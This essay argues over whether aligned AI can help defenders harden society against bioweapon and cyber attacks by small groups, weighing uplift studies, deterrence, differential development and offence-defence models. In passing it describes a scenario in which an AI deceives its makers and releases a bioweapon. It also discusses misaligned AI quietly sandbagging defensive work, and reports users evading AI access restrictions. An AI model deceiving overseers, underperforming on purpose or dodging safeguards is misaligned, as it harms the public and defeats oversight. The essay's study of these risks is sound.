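# Using aligned AI to defend civilisation against bioweapons and other attacks by small groups

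## What is the threat from small groups, and what does hardening mean?

Advanced AI may let a handful of people do damage that once took the resources of a state. Biological weapons are the most serious case, because a contagious disease can do harm far out of proportion to the effort of releasing it. Attacks on software, and on the computers that run power, water and hospitals, are a similar worry. One proposed answer is hardening, which means making likely targets difficult to attack and making society able to limit the damage and recover. AI could help with much of that work, including developing vaccines and repairing software.

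The AI used for defence would have to be aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its legitimate overseers intend, even when nobody checks. Otherwise, defenders would be opening their laboratories and networks to a system that might itself do harm. The threat considered here is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to hurt others, rather than AI causing harm against its users' wishes. A "small group" can be one person, a cell or a sect, as long as no state backs it.

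### Why deterrence works poorly

Fear of retaliation does much to restrain states. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that this fear depends on the aggressor expecting to be caught. Satellites can detect missile launches and forensic scientists can trace nuclear material, but a disease that takes a long time to appear may leave no clear trail to whoever released it. Investigators have become better at tracing biological attacks since 2001, but they are still not fully ready for the next one, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, as summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

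Even with good tracing, the threat of punishment would deter only some attackers. A government has territory, a population and its own survival to lose, but a lone attacker may have nothing comparable at stake, or may be willing to die.

The number of potential attackers also matters, because the world has about two hundred states but billions of people. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten thousand people could carry out a mass-casualty attack and that one in a million of them would try in any year. That gives one attempt a century. If a hundred million people had the ability, the same rate would give a hundred attempts a year. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has made the same argument without figures. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his fear that a potentially large number of people would kill on a huge scale if it became easy. The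 calculation assumes that ability and malice are unrelated. So far, people with one seem rarely to have had the other, which is one reason there have been few biological attacks. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, told Transformer that most people do not want to commit terrorism, and those who do seldom have the expertise and resources for a lethal biological weapon.

### What has held attackers back

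In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on three Tokyo commuter lines during the morning rush. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Although the weapon was chemical, people who work on biological risk often return to this case. The sect had also tried to use biological weapons. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary compilation whose figures are best taken as rough, reports that it had a billion-dollar budget and scientists with doctorates but failed to deploy either of the two biological agents it pursued. Money and trained people were evidently not enough, and a group of that size also has to organise specialists who may never have done this kind of work. Each additional member is another person who might reveal the plan.

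The anthrax letters sent to members of the US Congress and journalists in late 2001 look like the opposite case. The alleged sender, Bruce Ivins, was one of America's leading anthrax experts and worked at its main biodefence laboratory. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, discussed him in a January 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin and cautioned that nobody has established Ivins's guilt with total confidence. If the allegation is right, Ivins was one of the very few people ever to have the skill, the material and the workplace for such an attack, and he needed no accomplices who might give him away.

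Skill, materials, organisation and secrecy have all acted as barriers to attacks by small groups. AI most directly reduces the skill barrier. It might also replace some colleagues, which would make an attack easier to organise and to keep secret. It helps least with materials, since somebody still has to obtain and handle them.

The change is already visible in computer crime, where materials hardly matter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a lone political hacker and scattered profit-seeking criminals each running campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judges that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. The Irish Times reported that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants had used several commercial chatbots for propaganda, combat operations and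 weapons engineering, though neither this case nor the computer crime involved biology.

### How much AI helps a novice

Researchers call the help an attacker gets from an AI "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with the AI than with the tools they already had. A would-be attacker already has search engines, textbooks and video sites, so an AI that recites a fact from an encyclopedia provides very little uplift, even if the fact is alarming.

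In tests of knowledge, the uplift from AI looks large. SecureBio, an American non-profit, wrote 322 questions about why virology experiments go wrong. Biologists had long regarded this kind of practical knowledge as a barrier to misuse. Experts answering questions in their own specialties scored 22% on average. An OpenAI model from early 2025 scored about 45%, Moulange told Wiblin, and later models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

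In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how well people perform with AI, rather than how well models score alone. They gave novices hard biology problems to solve in writing or on a computer, with no laboratory work and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions for which expert scores existed. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. The samples were small. Ten people did the written and multiple-choice work, and 47 others, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the long computing tasks.

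Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the experiment in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. These models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters switched off. Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together approximated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The work took place in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

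Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

That is a striking result and a weak one statistically. To finish the sequence a participant had to succeed at every task in it, so the chance of finishing is the product of the chances for each:

P(core sequence) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Fairly good odds on each task still multiply to a small chance of completing them all. In a group of about 76 people, each with a 6% chance of finishing, the expected number of finishers is between four and five, and luck alone would typically shift that by about two. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by the non-profit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the comparison. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without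 AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rates they actually saw, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

They therefore also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, a step they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Those data are compatible with no effect or a doubling, but not with a fivefold gain. There were other hints of modest help. On the core task that most participants managed, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

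Wrong advice from the models seems to be one reason such high test scores led to so little success in the laboratory. SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, Homeland Security Newswire reports. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, also told the Hindustan Times that the answers came fast and looked plausible but were wrong. A lack of manual skill may also have held participants back, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. That obstacle would remain however good the models became, but newer models might not make the same mistakes, and developers have replaced the models of mid-2025 several times.

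Some of the trial's other limits could make the threat look larger than it is, and others could make it look smaller. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and its materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to join them into one continuous project. A real attacker would get no such help. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never gave a model an image of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. No public study has measured what a novice could do in a laboratory with a 2026 model.

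### How much it helps people with some training

Moulange thinks the field has focused on the wrong people. In the interview, Wiblin described the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise. People at the bottom would fail however much coaching they had, and people at the top need none. Coaching makes the most difference on the steep part in between, and where that part falls depends on how hard the project is. The people there might be near-novices for a simple attack, but they might all work for a state if the goal is something nobody has ever made.

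As evidence, Moulange cited Anthropic's own tests on biologists with doctorates. By his account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little uplift, Claude Opus 4 gave them a meaningful amount, and Claude Opus 4.5 took them close to a limit that Anthropic had set in advance as critical. Anthropic's report of September 2026 seems to conflict with part of this. In it, Anthropic says that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Both accounts describe improving models but differ on how soon the improvement began to matter, and both rely on Anthropic's tests of its own products.

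The same report describes five cases of biological work that Anthropic considered potentially useful for weapons. Two involved research on making dangerous viruses more dangerous, one involved a virology grant application, and two involved the computational study and design of toxins. The users had hidden their locations to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and several tried to disguise their work. In one case, Anthropic's filters had limited the user to its weakest models, and the company judged that they gave mostly clerical help. In another, a current model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour.

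None of these cases involved a small group in the sense used here. The users were working scientists, most with links to state institutions or state-funded programmes, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. It also withholds the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. The cases are better evidence that trained people with access to laboratories want frontier AI for sensitive work and will go to some trouble to get it.

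The line between protective and dangerous biology is hard to draw because much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both protection and attack. Research that explains how a virus escapes the immune system, for example, may help a vaccine designer and a weapons designer equally. Anthropic designed its filters to let most of the toxin work through because it could also lead to medicines.

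AI models other than chatbots are also relevant to the threat. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research centre, used a model trained on genetic sequences to design whole viruses that infect only bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, according to the Hindustan Times, which dates the announcement to August 2026. Moulange had already described the work in the January interview, whose published summary dates it to the previous September. He told Wiblin that some of the new viruses outperformed the best natural ones of their kind, and he treats the result as proof that engineered organisms can surpass those found in nature.

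In the defence journal War on the Rocks, Kaelber, who studies how viruses jump between species and uses AI design tools in his own research, takes a calmer view of the same experiment. Only about 5% of the designs were viable, and every viable one was at least 92% identical to a known virus. Turning a design into a living virus still took a good deal of skilled human labour. The team had also removed viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data.

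From this and similar work, Kaelber takes a position between those who expect AI to invent a civilisation-ending virus and those who expect it to add nothing. He argues that AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks, which lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways. The biggest change is in the proportion of designs that work. For one common kind of protein design, it rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025, which brings a project that needed a large team within reach of a small one. But the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing or replace the supplies and trained workers a project needs, though Kaelber estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the necessary skills.

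This view seems to fit the evidence so far best. It accounts for the novices who gained little in the laboratory and the trained people who appear to gain more, and it relies only on demonstrated capabilities. Its weakness is that it describes only the present, and Kaelber himself expects design tools to keep improving and automated laboratories to become more common in the 2030s.

No AI-enabled biological attack has come to light. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project on its own, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen. Estimates of the risk therefore rest on expert judgment. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic during 2026 at 1% to 2%. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100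 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. These figures show how worried informed people are, but they don't establish whether the worry is justified.

### Three responses

Someone who takes the risk seriously can try to withhold the dangerous capability, to find and stop the attacker, or to harden the target.

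Withholding means building models that refuse certain requests, filtering what gets through, and reserving the most sensitive abilities for vetted users. It gives some protection, as the case of the user limited to Anthropic's weakest models shows, but people can get around it. In one of the five cases, Anthropic banned a platform that was reselling access to its models, and the operator was back within days. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and Moulange notes that most specialised biological tools are already open in this way.

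Police, intelligence services and forensic laboratories try to find the attacker. They are most likely to succeed against groups that are large, talkative or already under suspicion. If AI lets two people do what used to take twenty, investigators have less to notice.

Hardening assumes that some attackers will get both the capability and the chance to attack, so the defender needs to know much less about them. A stockpile of protective masks works the same whoever released the disease and whichever AI model helped them, and it also works against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. This is why Kaelber's assessment of the threat leads him to hardening. He thinks that if the near-term danger is mostly altered versions of known viruses, the cornerstone of defence is the ability to counter pandemics of viruses we already know. Hardening may also deter some attackers whom the threat of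 punishment cannot, because an attacker who does not fear death may still not want to fail. Moulange argues that giving broad vaccines to soldiers and essential workers in advance would show an adversary that a new virus would not cripple society.

The categories can overlap. A company that checks orders for synthetic DNA makes an attack harder and may also catch the attacker. Such measures count as hardening here if they protect without anyone needing to know in advance who the attacker is.

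The main drawback of hardening is that someone has to pay for it before any attack has happened. Generous and colleagues consider all three approaches, which they call civil defence, model safeguards and counter-proliferation, and conclude that they have found no satisfactory answer to dangerous abilities spreading this widely. They raise no technical objection to civil defence, but worry that governments have always been reluctant to spend scarce money on threats that may never materialise.

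## Why might aligned AI help defenders more than attackers?

Governments could have hardened their societies against such attacks long before AI, but were reluctant to pay for it. The hope that AI will change this depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do. That idea comes from an older debate about whether civilisation can survive its own inventions.

### A world where destruction is easy

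In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

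Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery. If the government banned nuclear physics, students would wonder why, and some would work it out. The police could never confiscate all the glass and batteries. Bostrom expects that people would then destroy many cities, some for money or revenge and some out of curiosity.

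Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually bring capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. And people have such a wide range of motives that a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting global economic output by more than half for over a decade.

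Under this definition, a weapon can be dangerous in the hands of small groups without being very easy to make. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. If the same five people could instead make a disease that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In an early reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

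Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives a reason to think AI could bring such a world closer. Few people today have both the ability and the wish to release a plague, but AI could give the ability to a disturbed loner who lacked the discipline to acquire it. Amodei thinks the best objection is that such people may not use it, because a biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and might take months of patient work. He considers this protection too flimsy to rely on, partly because some terrorists are very patient.

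### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom's general remedy is strong global governance, together with policing thorough enough to stop nearly every attack while it is still being prepared. Such policing would require surveillance of almost everyone, which has its own dangers. But he also says a period of vulnerability can end when a new technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop attacks from doing unacceptable damage, and hardening is an attempt to end it this way.

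The strategy behind this is differential technological development, which Bostrom first set out in 2002. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that reduce the danger from other technologies. Even if every possible invention arrives eventually, it matters whether a vaccine comes before or after the weapon it protects against. If the weapon comes first, shortening the wait for the vaccine still gives attackers less time. Bostrom notes that even a month's delay could be important if every month without a defence carries a significant risk.

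He was already applying this reasoning to AI in 2002. In a passage that *Differential technological development*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes at length, he argues that developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence, while superintelligence might help to control nanotechnology. The current hope that aligned AI could help control engineered diseases and cyberattacks follows the same reasoning.

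In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) compare the strategy to promoting low-emission technologies to combat climate change. Besides defensive technologies, they recommend advancing safety technologies and substitutes, which offer similar benefits to a risky technology with less risk. They say the approach works only if people can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, and conclude that both are sometimes possible. AI labour would mainly help with timing, since a funder could speed up a defensive project without taking scientists away from other work. Prediction may stay difficult because so much biological research is dual-use.

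Somebody also has to want the safer technology first. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes the underlying problem as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including its markets, with differential technological development.

Bostrom himself does not expect the strategy to be enough in every case. It gains time, but it cannot solve the problem if the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances.

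### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the strategy into something closer to a political programme. His essay "My techno-optimism" responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin called his position "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, although Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, quotes him as saying that the "d" could also mean decentralised or differential. Like Bostrom, he wants to develop protective technology sooner. But he distrusts schemes that would save the world by giving great and secretive power to a few people, which would seem to rule out many forms of mass surveillance.

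Buterin restated the idea a year later in an essay published in Chinese as *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (2025). He asks for technologies that improve our ability to defend rather than harm, and spread power rather than concentrate it. He has in mind something like democratic Switzerland, not feudal lords in their castles. His examples of progress include work on open-source vaccines and a growing appreciation of clean indoor air. These are signs that people are working on defence, but they don't show that an attack would now do less damage.

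Giving defenders an advantage conflicts to some extent with spreading power. If everyone can run the best AI, no company or government can dominate the rest, but small groups planning attacks will have it too. Restricting it to vetted defenders gives them time to prepare, but also gives power to whoever does the vetting. Because Buterin is committed to decentralisation, he can't as easily rely on defenders having the best AI first.

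### The argument in six premises

The case for hardening society with AI combines differential technological development with some claims about AI itself:

1. Law-abiding actors will command more and better AI than small groups do.
2. A shortage of skilled labour is one of the main limits on defence.
3. AI can supply that labour.
4. Defenders will get the capability before attackers do.
5. Useful defences exist to be built.
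6. Defenders can trust the AI that does the work.

If all of these are true, defenders should be able to protect likely targets faster than small groups learn to attack them.

Law-abiding actors seem likely to have more AI, since training and running the best models takes enormous computing power. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could also run millions of copies of it, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. A small group might rent a few copies or download an older model. If open-weight models caught up, or criminals stole enough computing power, the defenders' advantage would shrink, and the outcome would depend more on how hard each target is to defend. Even a large advantage may help less than it appears to, because most of law-abiding actors' AI will be doing work unrelated to defence, such as customer service for banks.

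The amount of labour matters only if labour is what holds defence back. Suppose skilled work takes up a share s of the time needed to build and install a defence, and AI makes that work k times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

In a hypothetical project where skilled work takes half the time, AI that makes this work ten times as fast would make the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could at most double the project's speed. If skilled work took nine-tenths of the time, the same tenfold speedup would make the project more than five times as fast. Finding flaws in software is probably closer to the second case, and fitting air filters in every building closer to the first. Where factories, clinical trials or budgets limit progress, AI would mostly produce designs that wait to be built, tested or funded.

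How well AI can do the skilled work depends on the field. Amodei reports that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. AI's ability in laboratory biology is less certain. The trial in which novices gained little from mid-2025 models is discouraging for defenders too, because wrong advice would also mislead someone trying to make a vaccine. But defenders are often trained people with good laboratories, who appear to gain more from AI than novices do. If AI were a poor substitute for skilled people, much of the new threat would disappear along with the new defence. It would be worse if AI were good enough for attack but not for defence, which could happen if defence is harder.

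Most small groups are also short of skill, so AI eases the same shortage for attackers as for defenders. Defenders gain an advantage only if they have more AI, get it sooner, or have AI that refuses to work for attackers.

Alignment helps directly with this last possibility. An aligned model should assist a vaccine maker and refuse a terrorist, if it can tell them apart and the terrorist has not removed its safeguards. Amodei says that filters against biological misuse account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He worries that competitors will leave out such filters to save money, which would give attackers more access to the same AI labour.

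Getting the capability first helps defenders only if they act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for many years, raises this objection in a discussion started by *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He asks why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He adds that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences. These examples suggest that people tend to wait for harm before acting, though they don't show that defenders are unable to move first. Defenders who wait too long would have to prepare while attacks were already possible, just as if they had got the capability second.

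The AI also has to be trustworthy, or using it would leave defenders worse off. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, points out in the same discussion that misaligned AIs could fail to produce the crucial defences or could produce poor versions of them. Tom Davidson, who also studies AI risk, suggests that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and treat any excellent idea missing from the AI's list as evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubts that this would settle whether the AI is trustworthy. He says outside experts could list good reforms that OpenAI has not made, but people would still disagree about whether the omissions were sinister or merely reflected different priorities. If he is right, an untrustworthy AI could do a lot of visible defensive work while leaving out the most important parts.

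### Are there good enough defences to build?

Some people think technology generally favours defenders. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, an essay on the blog Splitting Infinity, argues that if attackers had the advantage, countries would constantly be at war, but most times and places have been peaceful. It recommends adding to defenders' advantage with wastewater monitoring, air filters, rapid vaccines and mathematically verified software.

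The list is plausible, but the essay confuses defence with deterrence in its historical argument. States may avoid war even when they cannot block an attack. Nuclear weapons, the essay's own example, have kept the peace through the threat of retaliation, which works poorly against small groups.

Amodei is more doubtful about biology. He supports early detection, air purification, better protective equipment and faster vaccines, and expects AI to help develop them, but he says that expectations of defence "should be limited". A disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment need large numbers of people to organise extremely quickly. Otherwise, much of the damage happens before the response begins. This is a serious problem for vaccines that scientists design after an outbreak. It is less of a problem for masks already in a cupboard or filters already in a building, which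 are among the measures Amodei supports. He is more hopeful about software, where he thinks defence might keep up with attack, or even outpace it, if people invest properly.

Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, reach a similar ranking. They judge that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, and that the balance in physical defence depends on the context. They describe these ratings as speculative. Because the advantage varies so much between fields, an AI that makes defenders better at everything could still leave some targets badly exposed. Where no useful defence exists, as in Bostrom's world of easy nuclear weapons, extra labour would achieve nothing and society would have to stop the attackers themselves.

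### Protecting targets or pursuing attackers

Buterin and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how often society will have to do that. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the lead author of AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligent AI. In one ending, the AI deceives its makers and destroys humanity with a bioweapon. Buterin accepts most of the story for the sake of argument but disputes this ending. Kokotajlo quotes Buterin's reply and answers it point by point.

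Buterin thinks a bioweapon is unlikely to eliminate humanity as cleanly as the scenario describes. He also argues that if the world's strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, as the scenario assumes, the second-strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. He wants defences that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") rather than ones that find and stop every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"). Stopping every attacker would take a dominant power that watches everyone, and a powerful AI could turn that surveillance system to its own use.

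Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better when it is available, but replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they could not feasibly protect everyone well enough to make killing impossible. He thinks some threats leave no choice but to go after the source, and he would decide case by case. For superintelligence, he would concentrate on alignment, so that whichever AIs lead the field at each stage can be trusted.

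The comparison with murder only partly applies to small groups. A society can survive if it catches murderers only after they kill, because each of them usually kills few people. With a contagious disease, the police would have to find the attacker before the release, and doing that reliably would require something like the surveillance Bostrom describes. Kokotajlo's point is therefore most persuasive for weapons that nobody can protect themselves against.

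His other objections depend on the attacker having the strongest AI in the world. For instance, he fears that defenders six months behind a hostile superintelligence would lose. Davidson replies that six months may matter little when physical infrastructure takes years to spread. A small group using a rented or downloaded model would not normally have such a lead, so Buterin's case for armour is stronger against small groups than against the enemy he was writing about. Buterin also concedes that his arguments work better if powerful AI arrives later than the scenario supposes, since people would have more time to build and install the defences.

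Barten and Martin consider a world in which many actors have AI powerful enough to attempt a takeover. They ask whether AI that reliably follows its owners' intentions could protect everyone else, and one of their main worries is that the law would restrict defenders. A security company's AI may have few legal options outside its clients' systems. A police AI could act only after someone had broken the law, and only on its own territory. An army's AI could go further, but another country might treat its actions as acts of war. Attackers can ignore these limits, although defenders may have more money, more public credibility and the help of the authorities. The legal problem is smaller when defenders protect targets, because a hospital can repair its own software without breaking into anyone else's.

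They also worry about what they call the "single domain theorem". Defence in depth normally lets one layer make up for the weaknesses of another. But if winning in one domain is enough for a takeover, attackers who can win there will succeed however well the other domains are defended. This follows from how they set up the problem, so "theorem" is too strong a name, but it matters for small groups as well, because perfect software security does not protect a city from a new virus. In the past, a group of hackers could not easily have switched to virology. If AI supplies the missing expertise, attackers will find it easier to choose whichever domain has the weakest defences.

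Barten and Martin conclude that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain, so a world that had solved alignment might still face an existential threat. In a comment on their article, the alignment writer Seth Herd argues that defences of the kind Buterin proposes would not hold against AI that can plan and invent at a superhuman level. He sees them as a stopgap that could provide months or years of greater safety, which he thinks might be crucial.

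### Better defences and sufficient defences

The claim that AI will improve defences is much more modest than the claim that defences will become good enough to rely on, so that society could safely let dangerous capabilities spread. The modest claim could be true even if defenders had no head start and defences stayed weak in several domains. AI would only have to do some useful work that people then put into practice. The stronger claim needs all six premises to hold in every domain where a small group could cause a catastrophe, for as long as the danger lasts.

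Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from easily available weapons by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a future weapon will be. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere within a thousandfold range, with each doubling equally likely. That range contains about ten doublings, so halving the number of willing attackers would prevent devastation in roughly one case in ten. For a millionfold range, it would do so in roughly one case in twenty.

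The same reasoning applies to defences. Within a thousandfold range, a measure that halved the harm from every attack would also prevent devastation in about one case in ten, while one that cut the harm to a hundredth would do so in about two-thirds of cases. These figures are only illustrative, because the assumption that each doubling is equally likely reflects ignorance. A defence that halves the deaths in a pandemic is worth having even if the pandemic does not threaten civilisation.

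Neither Buterin nor Amodei relies on defences alone. Buterin's 2025 essay proposes legal liability for people who develop, deploy and use AI, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025). The essay also suggests building a "soft pause" into industrial hardware, which could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99%. Amodei expects preventive safeguards to remain the main line of defence against biological attack until better technology shifts the balance.

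## When does the same technology favour defence over attack?

If AI doubled the skilled work that attackers and defenders could each do, one side would often benefit more than the other. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the offence–defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with defend, changes when both sides invest more. In its models of land invasions and software attacks, growth in investment helps the attacker while investment is low and helps the defender once it is high enough.

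### Gaps in the wall

An attacker can walk round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line, a string of forts along part of its eastern border, did not extend along the Belgian frontier, and Germany exploited this gap when it invaded in 1940. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

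Adding soldiers to both armies can also help the attacker at first and the defender later. Attackers usually need to outnumber defenders where they break through, by about three to one according to an old rule of thumb. Small armies cannot guard a whole front, so the attacker gathers its forces at a weak point, and as both armies grow, breakthroughs at first get larger. But only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place, so if both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to fill the whole front, leaving no weak points.

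Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A point defended as heavily as possible must withstand attack. With enough investment, the defender must be able to defend every point that heavily. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to overwhelm the defence at one or more points. Finally, the attack must do real damage if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it succeeds at none.

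Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Then 4% of the missiles get through, which is an average of 0.4 out of ten or 40 out of a thousand. The damage grows a hundredfold even though the defender still has two interceptors for every missile. To prevent this, the ship would have to surround itself with an almost solid wall of interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Whether AI eventually favours the defender in a given domain therefore depends largely on whether the defender can ever cover everything.

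### A worked example with software

In software, the points to defend are vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that each side finds a random selection of them and that the attacker can use any it finds that the defender has missed. The version below uses invented numbers for illustration and allows for defenders who find flaws but do not fix them.

A program has N flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds each one with probability d. The defender fixes a share f of its finds before the attacker can use them. The attacker can then use any given flaw with probability a(1 − df), and the chance that at least one usable flaw remains is:

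1 − (1 − a(1 − df))^N

With 100 flaws and two equally capable sides, the results are:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number of usable flaws if the defender fixes all its finds | Chance of at least one if the defender fixes all its finds | Chance of at least one if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
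| 99% | 1 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% | nearly 100% |

When both sides are poor at finding flaws, the attacker will probably have none to use. When each side finds half of them, the attacker has on average 25 that the defender has missed, and is almost certain to have at least one. When each side finds 99.9%, the defender misses so few that the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw falls to 9.5%. That is no higher than at the start, even though the attacker has become about a thousand times better at finding flaws.

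The average number of usable flaws starts to fall once each side finds more than half of all flaws, but the danger lasts much longer because an attacker may need only one. If a system has 100 flaws and both sides find 99% of them, there is still a 63% chance that the attacker finds at least one the defender missed. A defender who fixes only half the flaws it finds never becomes safe, because better tools make its position worse. When both sides find 99.9% of the flaws, that defender leaves about 50 usable.

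Defenders may also have more AI than attackers, which helps, but the lead has to be very large to make this program safe. If the defender finds and fixes 90% of the flaws and the attacker finds 10%, there is still a 63% chance that the attacker has found an unfixed flaw. If the defender finds and fixes 99% and the attacker finds 1%, that chance drops to about 1%.

These figures assume that the two sides search independently, so the attacker is as likely to find a flaw the defender missed as one the defender found. If both sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws. In the extreme case, two equally capable sides find all the same flaws, and a defender who fixes them in time leaves the attacker with none to exploit at any level of investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the flaws found by automated tools may overlap more than those found by human searchers,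 and they find that this would favour the defender.

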